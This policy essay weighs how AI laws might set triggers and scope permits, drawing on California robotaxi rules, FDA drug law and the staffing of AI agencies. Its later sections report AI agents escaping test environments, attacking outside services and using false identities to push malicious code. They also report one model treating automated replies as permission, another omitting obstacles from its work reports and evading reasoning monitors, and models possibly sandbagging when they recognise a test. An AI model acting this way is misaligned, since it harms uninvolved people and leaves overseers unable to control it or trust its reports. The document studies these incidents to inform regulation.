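A safety law should test models with the strongest set-up available to users, because a criminal would use it. But that set-up may not have been discovered by the time of the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled its scores. A model could therefore exceed a legal capability limit weeks after passing its official test, without any change to its weights, so officials would need the right to retest released models.

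A model may also recognize a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol and saw it reason about the evaluation environment. The cheating METR found may have raised Sol's scores, but a model that recognizes a test could also do badly on purpose. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehavior.

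A high score on a capability test is good evidence that a model has the ability, as long as it didn't get the score through a shortcut that doesn't require that ability. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. It is therefore safer to use a capability threshold to add duties than to remove them. A law could require more safeguards once any credible test shows a dangerous ability, but it shouldn't exempt a large model just because its developer's tests found none.

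Most benchmarks also become too easy within years or even months, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, which can remain in use as new tests replace old ones. On that scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. A legal threshold set on the scale would apply to the leading companies at about the same time.

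But the scale measures general ability, and an official couldn't tell from a model's overall score whether the model can help design a nerve agent. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

### Writing superintelligence into a statute

The Sanders-Casar bill bans systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, but "human" could mean an average person or the best expert. ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of levels. A prosecutor could cite this as superhuman performance. The defense would reply that puzzle games with fixed rules are a small part of human thought. It would add that ARC Prize doesn't even claim that Astra is artificial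 general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*, November 2026) that Bernie Sanders' bill would outlaw AI systems already in use. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

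Schlangen then cites the sponsors' own press release against them. In the release, reposted by the Orlando Advocate, they said that people had learned AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Schlangen adds that METR recently estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a system that automates research is covered anyway.

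A court could read the clause more narrowly, as applying only to a system that can run the whole research process without people, but the sponsors' description would make that reading harder to defend. The uncertainty matters because, according to Schlangen, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer with test results as far apart as Sol's might not know whether its model has a banned trait, and a prosecutor could call it reckless to release the model anyway. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. That bill would need to define the term, which the current bill uses only once and does not define.

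*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes proposals to ban AGI that define the banned system as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that such a rule can't apply until after the damage, when no one is left to enforce it. Courts can tolerate a vague boundary between murder and manslaughter because a mistake there doesn't end civilization. Companies would also exploit a vague ban as they exploit tax law, by staying just within the rules while doing most of what the law was meant to prevent.

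The lawyer's model is arms control, which uses precise quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The post suggests similarly precise limits for AI on precursors such as autonomous replication, gaining resources at scale and systematic deception, though only as illustrations. It warns that policymakers left to themselves will choose compute caps, and that companies will get around them.

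This answers the complaint about timing but doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Different inspectors weighing the same plutonium will get nearly the same answer, but no one can yet measure systematic deception that consistently. Compute is the closest thing AI has to a weight, and it is the measure the lawyer distrusts.

The Sanders-Casar bill already does part of what the lawyer wants, because it bans precursors as well as the final result. Schlangen's criticism shows why loose wording is a problem in such a ban. The earlier in development a ban applies, the more existing and useful systems it is likely to cover. A better draft would replace "could lead to" with a closed list and specify a test for each trait. For research automation, the test might be whether a model can complete a set of research projects without human help. The sponsors would then have to decide how many completed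 projects would trigger the ban, and METR's experience suggests they would also need a rule about cheating.

### One model, many purposes, and small companies

Purpose is easy to state for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a general model has no single purpose before someone uses it. Any purpose its developer declares is better evidence of how the company markets the model than of what the model can do. Broad categories of use have the opposite problem of covering too much, as with the Texas bill that might have covered an ordinary job advertisement.

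For known harms, rules based on purpose remain suitable as technology changes. A rule about unfair hiring can stay the same whether the software is a simple formula or a frontier model.

Company size is the easiest of the four to check, because accountants already audit spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This is true if the goal is to find the leading companies, but the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. If each year methods become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $66 million in two years. A company could then build it and stay far below a $1 billion spending trigger.

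A small company can also download a large company's open model and train it further. Using 10²³ operations on H100 chips at half speed would take about 56,000 chip-hours, or around $112,000 at $2 an hour. For less than one engineer's salary, the company might add dangerous knowledge or remove safeguards. Ansari cites researchers who would begin with voluntary guidance for such companies and legal duties for the original developer. This approach can work only while the original developer controls access to the model.

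### Which trigger for which lever

A ceiling on training has to apply before the model exists, so it has to be set in compute, despite the faults of that measure. Some agency must be able to lower the ceiling, as often as measured gains in training efficiency require. A yearly review is probably enough if efficiency improves about threefold a year. If it improves about sixtyfold, the ceiling could be out of date before the review was over, and limits on chips or on research would have to replace it.

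Model approval works better with two triggers. Planned compute can determine who must apply, and capability tests can determine what safeguards the model needs. Officials should also be able to require an application for a smaller model that performs unexpectedly well. Capability could replace compute as the first trigger if independent testers, using different set-ups, regularly reached similar results and could predict a large model's dangerous abilities from smaller ones.

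Spending is the best trigger for a company license and for duties that concern the whole organization, such as audits and security. It would become a poor trigger if companies below the threshold began to cause serious incidents. Records of those incidents would show where the companies got their models. A law could prepare for such incidents by adding a separate duty for anyone who publishes the weights of a highly capable model, whatever the company's size.

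Scope permits and rules on uses have to depend on purpose, and a permit can support this by listing users and tools. Compulsory insurance, unlike liability, needs a trigger before harm occurs. If the required cover rises with dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, an insurer would have had to decide in June whether Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours.

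## Do limits on scope hold after the permit is granted?

A permit that lists users and tools gives officials something to check, but it doesn't by itself ensure compliance. The drug-discovery permit could fail if the developer sold the agent to a bank, if a laboratory connected it to a firewall, or if the agent got into the firewall while trying to finish an experiment, without anyone intending it. Regulators have a good deal of experience with sellers and customers who go beyond a permit, mostly from drugs and medical devices, but very little with products that do so themselves, though driverless cars have given them some.

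### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the closest thing to a scope permit for AI, with separate permits for testing and deployment. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require a company to submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one. For heavy trucks, each stage requires 500,000 miles.

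The application also names the cars' "operational design domain", the conditions they are built for, such as types of road, speeds and weather. A company that wants to serve a larger area has to file an amended application and wait for the DMV to approve it, according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet the commission's own requirements, which the 2026 rules leave unchanged, according to the law firm Covington (2026). For example, CBS News reported that Waymo's plans for San Diego still depended on the commission after the DMV enlarged the company's permitted area.

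Few companies get through all the stages. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and only Waymo has a deployment permit.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also used to have permits for driverless cars. In San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Officials met with the company the next day. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video shown to officials ended at the first stop, and that the department learned about the second movement from another government agency. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the whole video. The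 DMV received the full footage on October 13 and suspended two permits on October 24.

The DMV's grounds for suspending Cruise included unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information, according to CBS News. It did not accuse Cruise of driving outside its permitted area, and Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and requesting a hearing would not have lifted it. Despite this power, the DMV spent more than a week judging the crash without a record of its most important few seconds. An authority that relies on a developer's logs would have the same problem. It should receive some records directly from the cloud provider or the customer, so that finding a gap doesn't depend on luck.

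The 2026 rules give California more ways to act. Until July, police could not ticket a car with no driver. Officers in San Bruno could not ticket a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it operates.

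The California DMV used its power to limit where driverless cars operate on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's from every freeway in the state. Three Waymo taxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections for similar incidents in May. Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

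California's ban on Waymo freeway driving shows one advantage of scope permits. The DMV removed the part of the service it considered dangerous and left the rest running, so more than 1,000 Waymo taxis in Los Angeles could stay on surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

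But the case also shows that some limits are much harder to keep than others. A company can program a car to stay off every freeway on a map, but a construction zone may appear overnight, so the car has to recognize it to stay out. The DMV in effect replaced a limit that depended on the car's judgment with one that didn't. An AI authority would do the same if it required the laboratory to withhold the firewall password instead of relying on the instruction "use this only for drug discovery".

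### Drugs and the doctor's discretion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for the uses listed on its label. The manufacturer may promote the drug only for those uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others.

Doctors use that freedom often. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, studied 160 common drugs and estimated that 21 percent of their use in 2001 was for purposes the FDA had not approved. They found little or no scientific support for 73 percent of that off-label use. Doctors prescribed gabapentin, then approved only for epilepsy, off-label 83 percent of the time. Its manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting the drug for unapproved uses, but doctors broke no rule simply by prescribing it for those uses.

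Off-label prescribing sometimes benefits patients. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. Patients had harmful side effects 44 percent more often when they took a drug off-label, but the difference more or less disappeared when strong evidence supported the off-label use. Doctors sometimes find good new uses long before a company applies for approval, and a strict ban would deprive patients of those treatments.

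The comparison with drugs is a reason to worry about putting an AI permit on the developer alone. Doctors have years of training and can lose their licenses or be taken to court, yet they still prescribe off-label about a fifth of the time. A laboratory manager with a capable general agent and a deadline has less to lose, and trying an agent on a new task takes almost no money or effort. If Congress copied drug law, the laboratory's network project would be legal as long as the developer hadn't advertised the agent for that use.

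Drug law has a stricter model for a few dangerous products. Because thalidomide causes severe birth defects, the FDA required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register when it approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. Women who could become pregnant had to take pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could fill prescriptions only through this system. Doctors still prescribed thalidomide mostly for cancer, years before the FDA approved that use in 2006. The system controlled who got the drug and under what precautions, but did little to limit which diseases it was used for. That was probably the right priority, since the danger to a fetus is the same whatever disease the mother has.

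### AI medical devices and planned changes

The FDA authorizes medical software for an intended use, which can be very narrow. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease without needing a doctor to interpret them. The authorization covered adults with diabetes and one model of camera. A company must file again before giving such a device a major new purpose.

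Software changes more often than drugs do, so in December 2022 Congress allowed companies to include a plan for future changes in their applications. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It includes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make those changes without a new application, as long as they stay within the device's intended use. For example, it might add a second camera once the program has proved as accurate with it as with the first.

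This would suit the drug-discovery agent well. The developer could get advance approval to add new scientific databases, or to retrain the model on recent chemistry, provided the new version passed the original tests. The developer would still need to file a new application to let the agent run computer networks. The authority would not have to review every weekly update, a requirement that might otherwise make scope permits unworkable for software.

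How well the limits hold in practice is less clear. Doctors may use an authorized device for other purposes, as they may with drugs, and the FDA's public list doesn't show how hospitals use the devices, only what each is intended for. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 950 AI devices authorized up to November 2024, 60 of which had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These recalls concerned faulty devices, so they are little help in judging use outside the permitted scope.

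Change plans also depend on a good test. A company can promise in advance that retrained software will detect at least as much eye disease as the old version, and anyone with enough eye photographs can check. No comparable test shows whether a retrained agent will stay out of systems it shouldn't enter, and the events of 2026 suggest that this behavior can change from one model to the next.

### Agents outside their scope in 2026

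In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had accessed four other public services (MeriTalk). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations because a mistake had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar case. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

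The best-documented case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst incident, an agent used false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

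Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, about one in five, compared with one of Sol's 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI acknowledges that it contributed to this by deliberately allowing internet access, switching off some safety filters and giving no specific instruction against using the internet this way. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. But some agents went outside the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task within it. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28 through general security monitoring.

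AISI then built a simulation to see whether newer models would do the same. It ran the tests before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber filters off. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

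Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A permit rule that a person must approve risky steps doesn't work if the agent, or a busy chemist, treats a vague answer as a yes.

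OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite about Astra. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than Sol did, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Both results may be right, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI modeled its test on an incident in which an agent had already gone wrong. Astra may also have recognized that AISI's environment was a simulation, and OpenAI lists test awareness as a limitation of its own results too.

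In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping one release and publishing this finding about another, but it alone decided whether each model was good enough to release.

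### When nobody chose to break the rule

If the developer sells the drug-discovery agent to a bank, the case resembles Warner-Lambert's off-label promotion of gabapentin, and the authority could look for evidence in contracts and advertisements. If the laboratory connects the agent to its firewall, it resembles a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label, except that drug law allows such prescribing, while the AI permit forbids this use of the agent. In both cases a person made a decision that the prospect of losing a permit could have changed.

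The situation is different when an AI agent gets into the firewall by itself, because a drug can't seek out new patients on its own. Waymo's cars are a little closer, since nobody at the company told them to enter a construction zone. But a car that drives past the cones has failed to recognize a limit or respond to it, whereas AISI's agents kept searching for a way through and used deception when it seemed useful. An employee who exceeds orders might be a better comparison, but employees worry about losing their jobs and going to prison, and nobody knows how to make an AI agent reliably care about the terms of a permit.

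California law makes the manufacturer of a self-driving car responsible for correcting what its software does, whatever anyone intended. An AI permit could similarly count every out-of-scope act by an agent as a breach by whoever controls the agent's access. That would usually be the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers, but it might be both the developer and the laboratory if the agent has the laboratory's passwords. This rule would give companies a reason to prevent such acts, but it wouldn't specify how to prevent them.

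### Failed limits or missing barriers

Senator Sanders's office cites the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as reasons for a pause and a ban. On this reading, scope limits have been tested and have failed. Developers and a government institute, all with expert staff, gave agents a defined task, and the agents went beyond it. Small laboratories would do worse. Better instructions reduced the problem in AISI's simulation but didn't remove it. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so a clean test result before the permit is granted is becoming weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterward.

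The other reading is that these organizations mostly wrote limits down without enforcing them. AISI's agents used an open internet connection and did not try to break through the barrier around AISI's internal systems. Anthropic's and Meta's models also used connections that someone had left open by mistake. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it cut off its most capable models' internet access when it resumed training them.

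The second reading fits the AISI, Anthropic and Meta cases better, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It may also fit future models less well. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). A barrier that contained Sol might therefore not contain Astra, although the models had their cyber safeguards off and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

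The incidents are therefore strong evidence against permits that only state a purpose, but much weaker evidence against permits that control which passwords, connections and accounts an agent has, as long as the controls are strong enough for the particular model. Before granting a permit, the authority should have outsiders use that model, with the filters off, to attack the controls. If the model gets past them, a narrower list of tasks won't help, and the decision belongs to whoever approves models or sets a ceiling.

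The outside check matters as much as the barrier. OpenAI measured Astra as an improvement on Sol, and the only other measurement the public had came from AISI. Similarly, California's DMV learned from another agency what it had not learned in its meeting with Cruise.

Even if the barrier alone enforces the limit, a permit is useful because companies don't always build the barrier on their own. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. A permit would force someone to revisit it at each renewal, and would make the barrier a legal condition that a sales department couldn't waive. Like other limits on use, however, a permit wouldn't cover the tests a company runs before applying for it, and most of the known incidents happened in tests.

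### What a trial would have to measure

Nobody has yet run a scope permit for a general AI agent, so the case for one rests on analogies and on a few bad weeks in test environments. A government could try it with the twenty drug-discovery laboratories. The trial would need at least these measurements:

| Measurement | Source | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to leave the scope per 1,000 tasks, counted separately for developer, laboratory and agent | Records from networks and tools, not the agent's own account | Each calls for a different remedy |
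| Share of attempts that the access controls stop | The same records, plus attacks by outside testers | Separates a well-behaved agent from a strong barrier |
| Time until someone notices | Time stamps | AISI's agents were active for up to three days |
| Behavior in tests compared with ordinary work | Matched tasks of both kinds | A model may behave better when it recognizes a test |
| Permitted work that the limits block, and time to amend the permit | Reports from the laboratories | Limits that are too tight tempt people to get around them |

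The first measurement is harder than it looks, because serious breaches should be rare. To compare two sets of controls, the government needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks in each group. Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two breach rates, and the number 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance. Suppose one set of controls allows a breach in every 1,000 tasks and a better one halves that. The formula gives about 47,000 tasks per group. If each group completes 100 experiments a week, the trial takes nine years, by which time the model will be a museum piece.

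Simulations that tempt the agent to misbehave are much faster. About 40 runs each would be enough to show the gap between Astra's 29.2 percent and Sol's 6.3 percent. A trial should use such simulations to compare controls, and use the real laboratories mainly to check whether the simulations resemble real work. Giving some real laboratories an agent with open access just to see what happens would also be wrong, so that comparison has to stay in a simulation.

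The trial can estimate how many breaches the monitors will miss by having inspectors plant fake ones without warning. If the monitors catch 40 of 50 planted breaches, they are finding about 80 percent, so 12 real breaches in their reports suggest a true total of about 15. The estimate will be too low if a capable agent hides its breaches better than the inspectors hide theirs. Thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so at least some of the fakes should come from a model that is trying to hide them.

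The government should decide before the trial what would end it. A sensible limit would be a single escape by the agent through the access controls, since that would mean the permit's boundary depends on the agent's cooperation. A laboratory connecting an extra database without asking would call for only a warning or a faster process for amending permits. If half the laboratories did it, the permit was probably too narrow.

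## Who must decide, and do they have the means?

Somebody would have to run that trial, read the network records and cut the agent off if it escaped. A small office could probably do this for twenty laboratories. Deciding which companies may build frontier models, or which models may go on sale, would take far more people and, in the United States, a new law.

The table shows whom each kind of rule depends on once a legislature has passed it.

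| Lever | Who must act | Who else it depends on | Who must prove what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit with a scope limit | The developer applies; the regulator decides and handles amendments | Customers, who must stay within the scope; auditors, who read the logs | The developer: the named use is safe enough | The new use stays illegal |
| License | The developer applies; the regulator inspects the company | Auditors | The developer: it is fit to do the work | The company stays out of the business |
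| Model approval | The developer submits evidence; the regulator tests and decides | Outside testers | The developer: the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |
| Ceiling | The regulator measures training runs and lowers the limit | Chip suppliers, which know who has the hardware; foreign governments, which must adopt a similar limit | The government: the run was too large | The ban stays, but it means less every year |
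| Duties on the company | The developer publishes and reports; an auditor checks | A regulator or attorney general willing to enforce | The government: the company broke a duty, or its model is dangerous | The model goes on sale |
| Regulation of uses | The provider assesses its system; the regulator updates the list of uses | Customers, who may change the purpose | The provider documents compliance; the government proves a breach | A use that isn't on the list stays legal |
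| Liability | The victim sues; a court decides | Insurers | The victim: harm and its cause, and often carelessness | The victim bears the loss |

If Congress passes nothing, only liability works in every state, because American courts already hear claims for injury.

A staff shortage delays models under a law that requires approval, but not under a law that imposes duties on companies. Developers kept waiting will complain until someone hires more examiners, but hardly anyone notices when an office that supervises audits loses half its staff. A president who dislikes a law on company duties could quietly weaken it by leaving posts empty.

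### Staff and money

The figures for the three older agencies are rounded and mostly date from 2024, before the Trump administration cut federal staff. The FDA alone announced 3,500 job cuts in 2025.

| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget | Time for a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | About 18,000 | About $7 billion, nearly half of it from industry fees | About a year for a standard new drug, eight months for a priority one |
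| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About 45,000, mostly in air traffic control | About $20 billion | Five to nine years for a new type of aircraft |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | About $950 million, mostly from fees | Four years for two reactors in Georgia, licensed in 2012; a 2025 executive order set a limit of 18 months |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget | It approves no models before release |
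| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | $80 million to $90 million | It has no power to approve |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | It has no power to approve |

The totals exaggerate the gap, since the FDA also inspects food and the FAA directs air traffic. But the American center would be small even as a department of one of the other agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding at about $15 million in mid-2026 and AISI's at almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, leaves out the loan and says the center gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

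Suppose a proper review of one frontier model takes ten specialists six months, at a full cost of $300,000 a year each. Each review would then cost $1.5 million. The center could pay for ten reviews if it did nothing else and bought no computing time. Reviewing thirty models would cost $45 million, about three times the center's budget but less than one percent of the FDA's.

Congress has had trouble providing even that. A draft bill would have authorized $100 million, but a House rule limited the committee working on a later bill to $20 million. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could know yet exactly what the center would need.

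More money wouldn't solve all of the center's problems. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center got a new name in the fall, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but by November it still had no permanent head. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News. Some people think this arrangement will bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the industry.

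The center's expertise also makes little difference if no one has to use it. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline in June, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders had more influence. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several weaknesses in their mid-2026 models, but credited the American center with none.

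### Six months against seven weeks

A six-month review would be quick by the FDA's standards. Epoch AI found that the lead among AI models changed hands about every seven weeks (the median from February 2024 to June 2026). At that pace, the lead would change three or four times during one review:

26 weeks / 7 weeks ≈ 3.7

The effect of a delay depends on who has to wait. If every developer waits six months, their models come out in the same order, only later, but a company that has to wait alone could fall far behind. In a 2025 study that put 38 benchmarks on one scale, the ten best models were within about four months of each other, so a six-month delay could push the leader out of the top ten. Foreign developers not covered by the law would also gain on those that had to wait.

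A review also ties up examiners. The average number of models under review at any time is

L = λ × W

where λ is the number of applications per year and W is the length of a review in years. Thirty applications a year and half a year each make fifteen reviews at once, or 150 specialists in teams of ten. If the authority can finish only twenty reviews a year, the backlog grows by ten models annually. After two years, a new applicant would wait a year before anyone opened its file, by which time the developer would probably want to sell something else.

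The White House's June order is much less demanding. Developers may voluntarily give the government certain models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A month fits within the seven weeks and is long enough to run many automated tests, but hardly long enough to agree on new tests if the model does something unexpected.

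An authority could combine the two by reviewing most models for a month and taking longer only with those that show a dangerous ability. It could also give some users access early. In late June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while other customers still had to wait. That order is sensible for a model that finds security flaws, but a hospital that wants the same model for research still has to wait.

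### Two errors and unequal blame

An authority that approves models can let a dangerous one through or hold back a safe one. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do in that case, and *B* the benefit people lose if the authority holds back a safe model. Release is worthwhile on average if

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or p < B / (B + H)

If the benefit is $2 billion and the harm is $198 billion, the authority should release the model when the chance of danger is below 1 percent.

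An official may not weigh the two errors that way. If a model she approved shuts down a power grid, a congressional committee will question her about the approval. If she delays a model that would have found a new antibiotic, the patients who die without the drug will never know about her decision. If she therefore counts each dollar of visible harm ten times, the highest chance of danger she will accept falls to about 0.1 percent. She will then refuse a model with a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, although releasing it would benefit society by about $1 billion on average.

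In drug regulation, for example, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. She deserved it, but an official who approved a good drug a year early would probably not receive one.

Regulators are blamed for delay when the people it harms know they are being harmed. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, and the agency sped up access.

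AI developers are even better placed to complain. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026, the company was valued at over $900 billion and said hundreds of millions of people were using one of them. Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the restrictions on June 30. Eighteen days is fast for any regulator. The review may have found that the risk was under control, but Anthropic also had the Treasury secretary working on its behalf, which few drug companies have had.

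So an AI official might err in the other direction. If she counts each dollar lost to delay ten times, her limit rises to about 9 percent. She would then approve a model with a 5 percent chance of doing $198 billion of harm, even though approving it would cost society about $8 billion on average.

A disaster could reverse this within a week. Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a group concerned about AI risk, expects that after a severe enough incident the public might want the government to interfere with AI companies just for the sake of interfering. An authority that had been too lenient would then become too strict, and neither policy would be based much on the evidence about a particular model.

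### Who gains from a license

A license keeps out everyone who doesn't have one, so its holders can gain whether or not it makes anyone safer. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities, and it didn't admit a single new major airline. Congress then ended the board's control over routes and fares, which had protected existing airlines from competition. It kept the FAA's separate safety certificates, and flying continued to get safer.

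Occupational licensing gives another reason for doubt. In 2015 the Obama White House reviewed the research and found that licensing generally raised prices, while most studies found no improvement in quality. The review shows that people can keep justifying licenses on safety grounds without evidence to support them. Hairdressers and florists are still a poor guide to frontier AI, where the possible harm is much greater.

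A license for AI developers should therefore depend only on safety and security, and the law shouldn't let officials consider whether the market "needs" another developer. Even a safety test applied in good faith favors large companies. If an application costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and delay, it adds about 6 percent to the cost of the invented developer's $340 million training run, but 50 percent to the cost of a newcomer's $40 million run. This difference encourages the concentration that Kapoor and Narayanan feared. A compute threshold that exempts the newcomer helps only while its training runs stay below the threshold.

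Large companies can also influence decisions about their rivals. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the June restrictions followed a warning from an Amazon researcher, which Amazon's chief executive passed on to the government. Amazon sells its own models but has also invested billions in Anthropic, so its motive is unclear. The warning may have been justified. A public procedure would have required written evidence and a chance for Anthropic to answer it before the models went offline.

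### What delegation did in aviation

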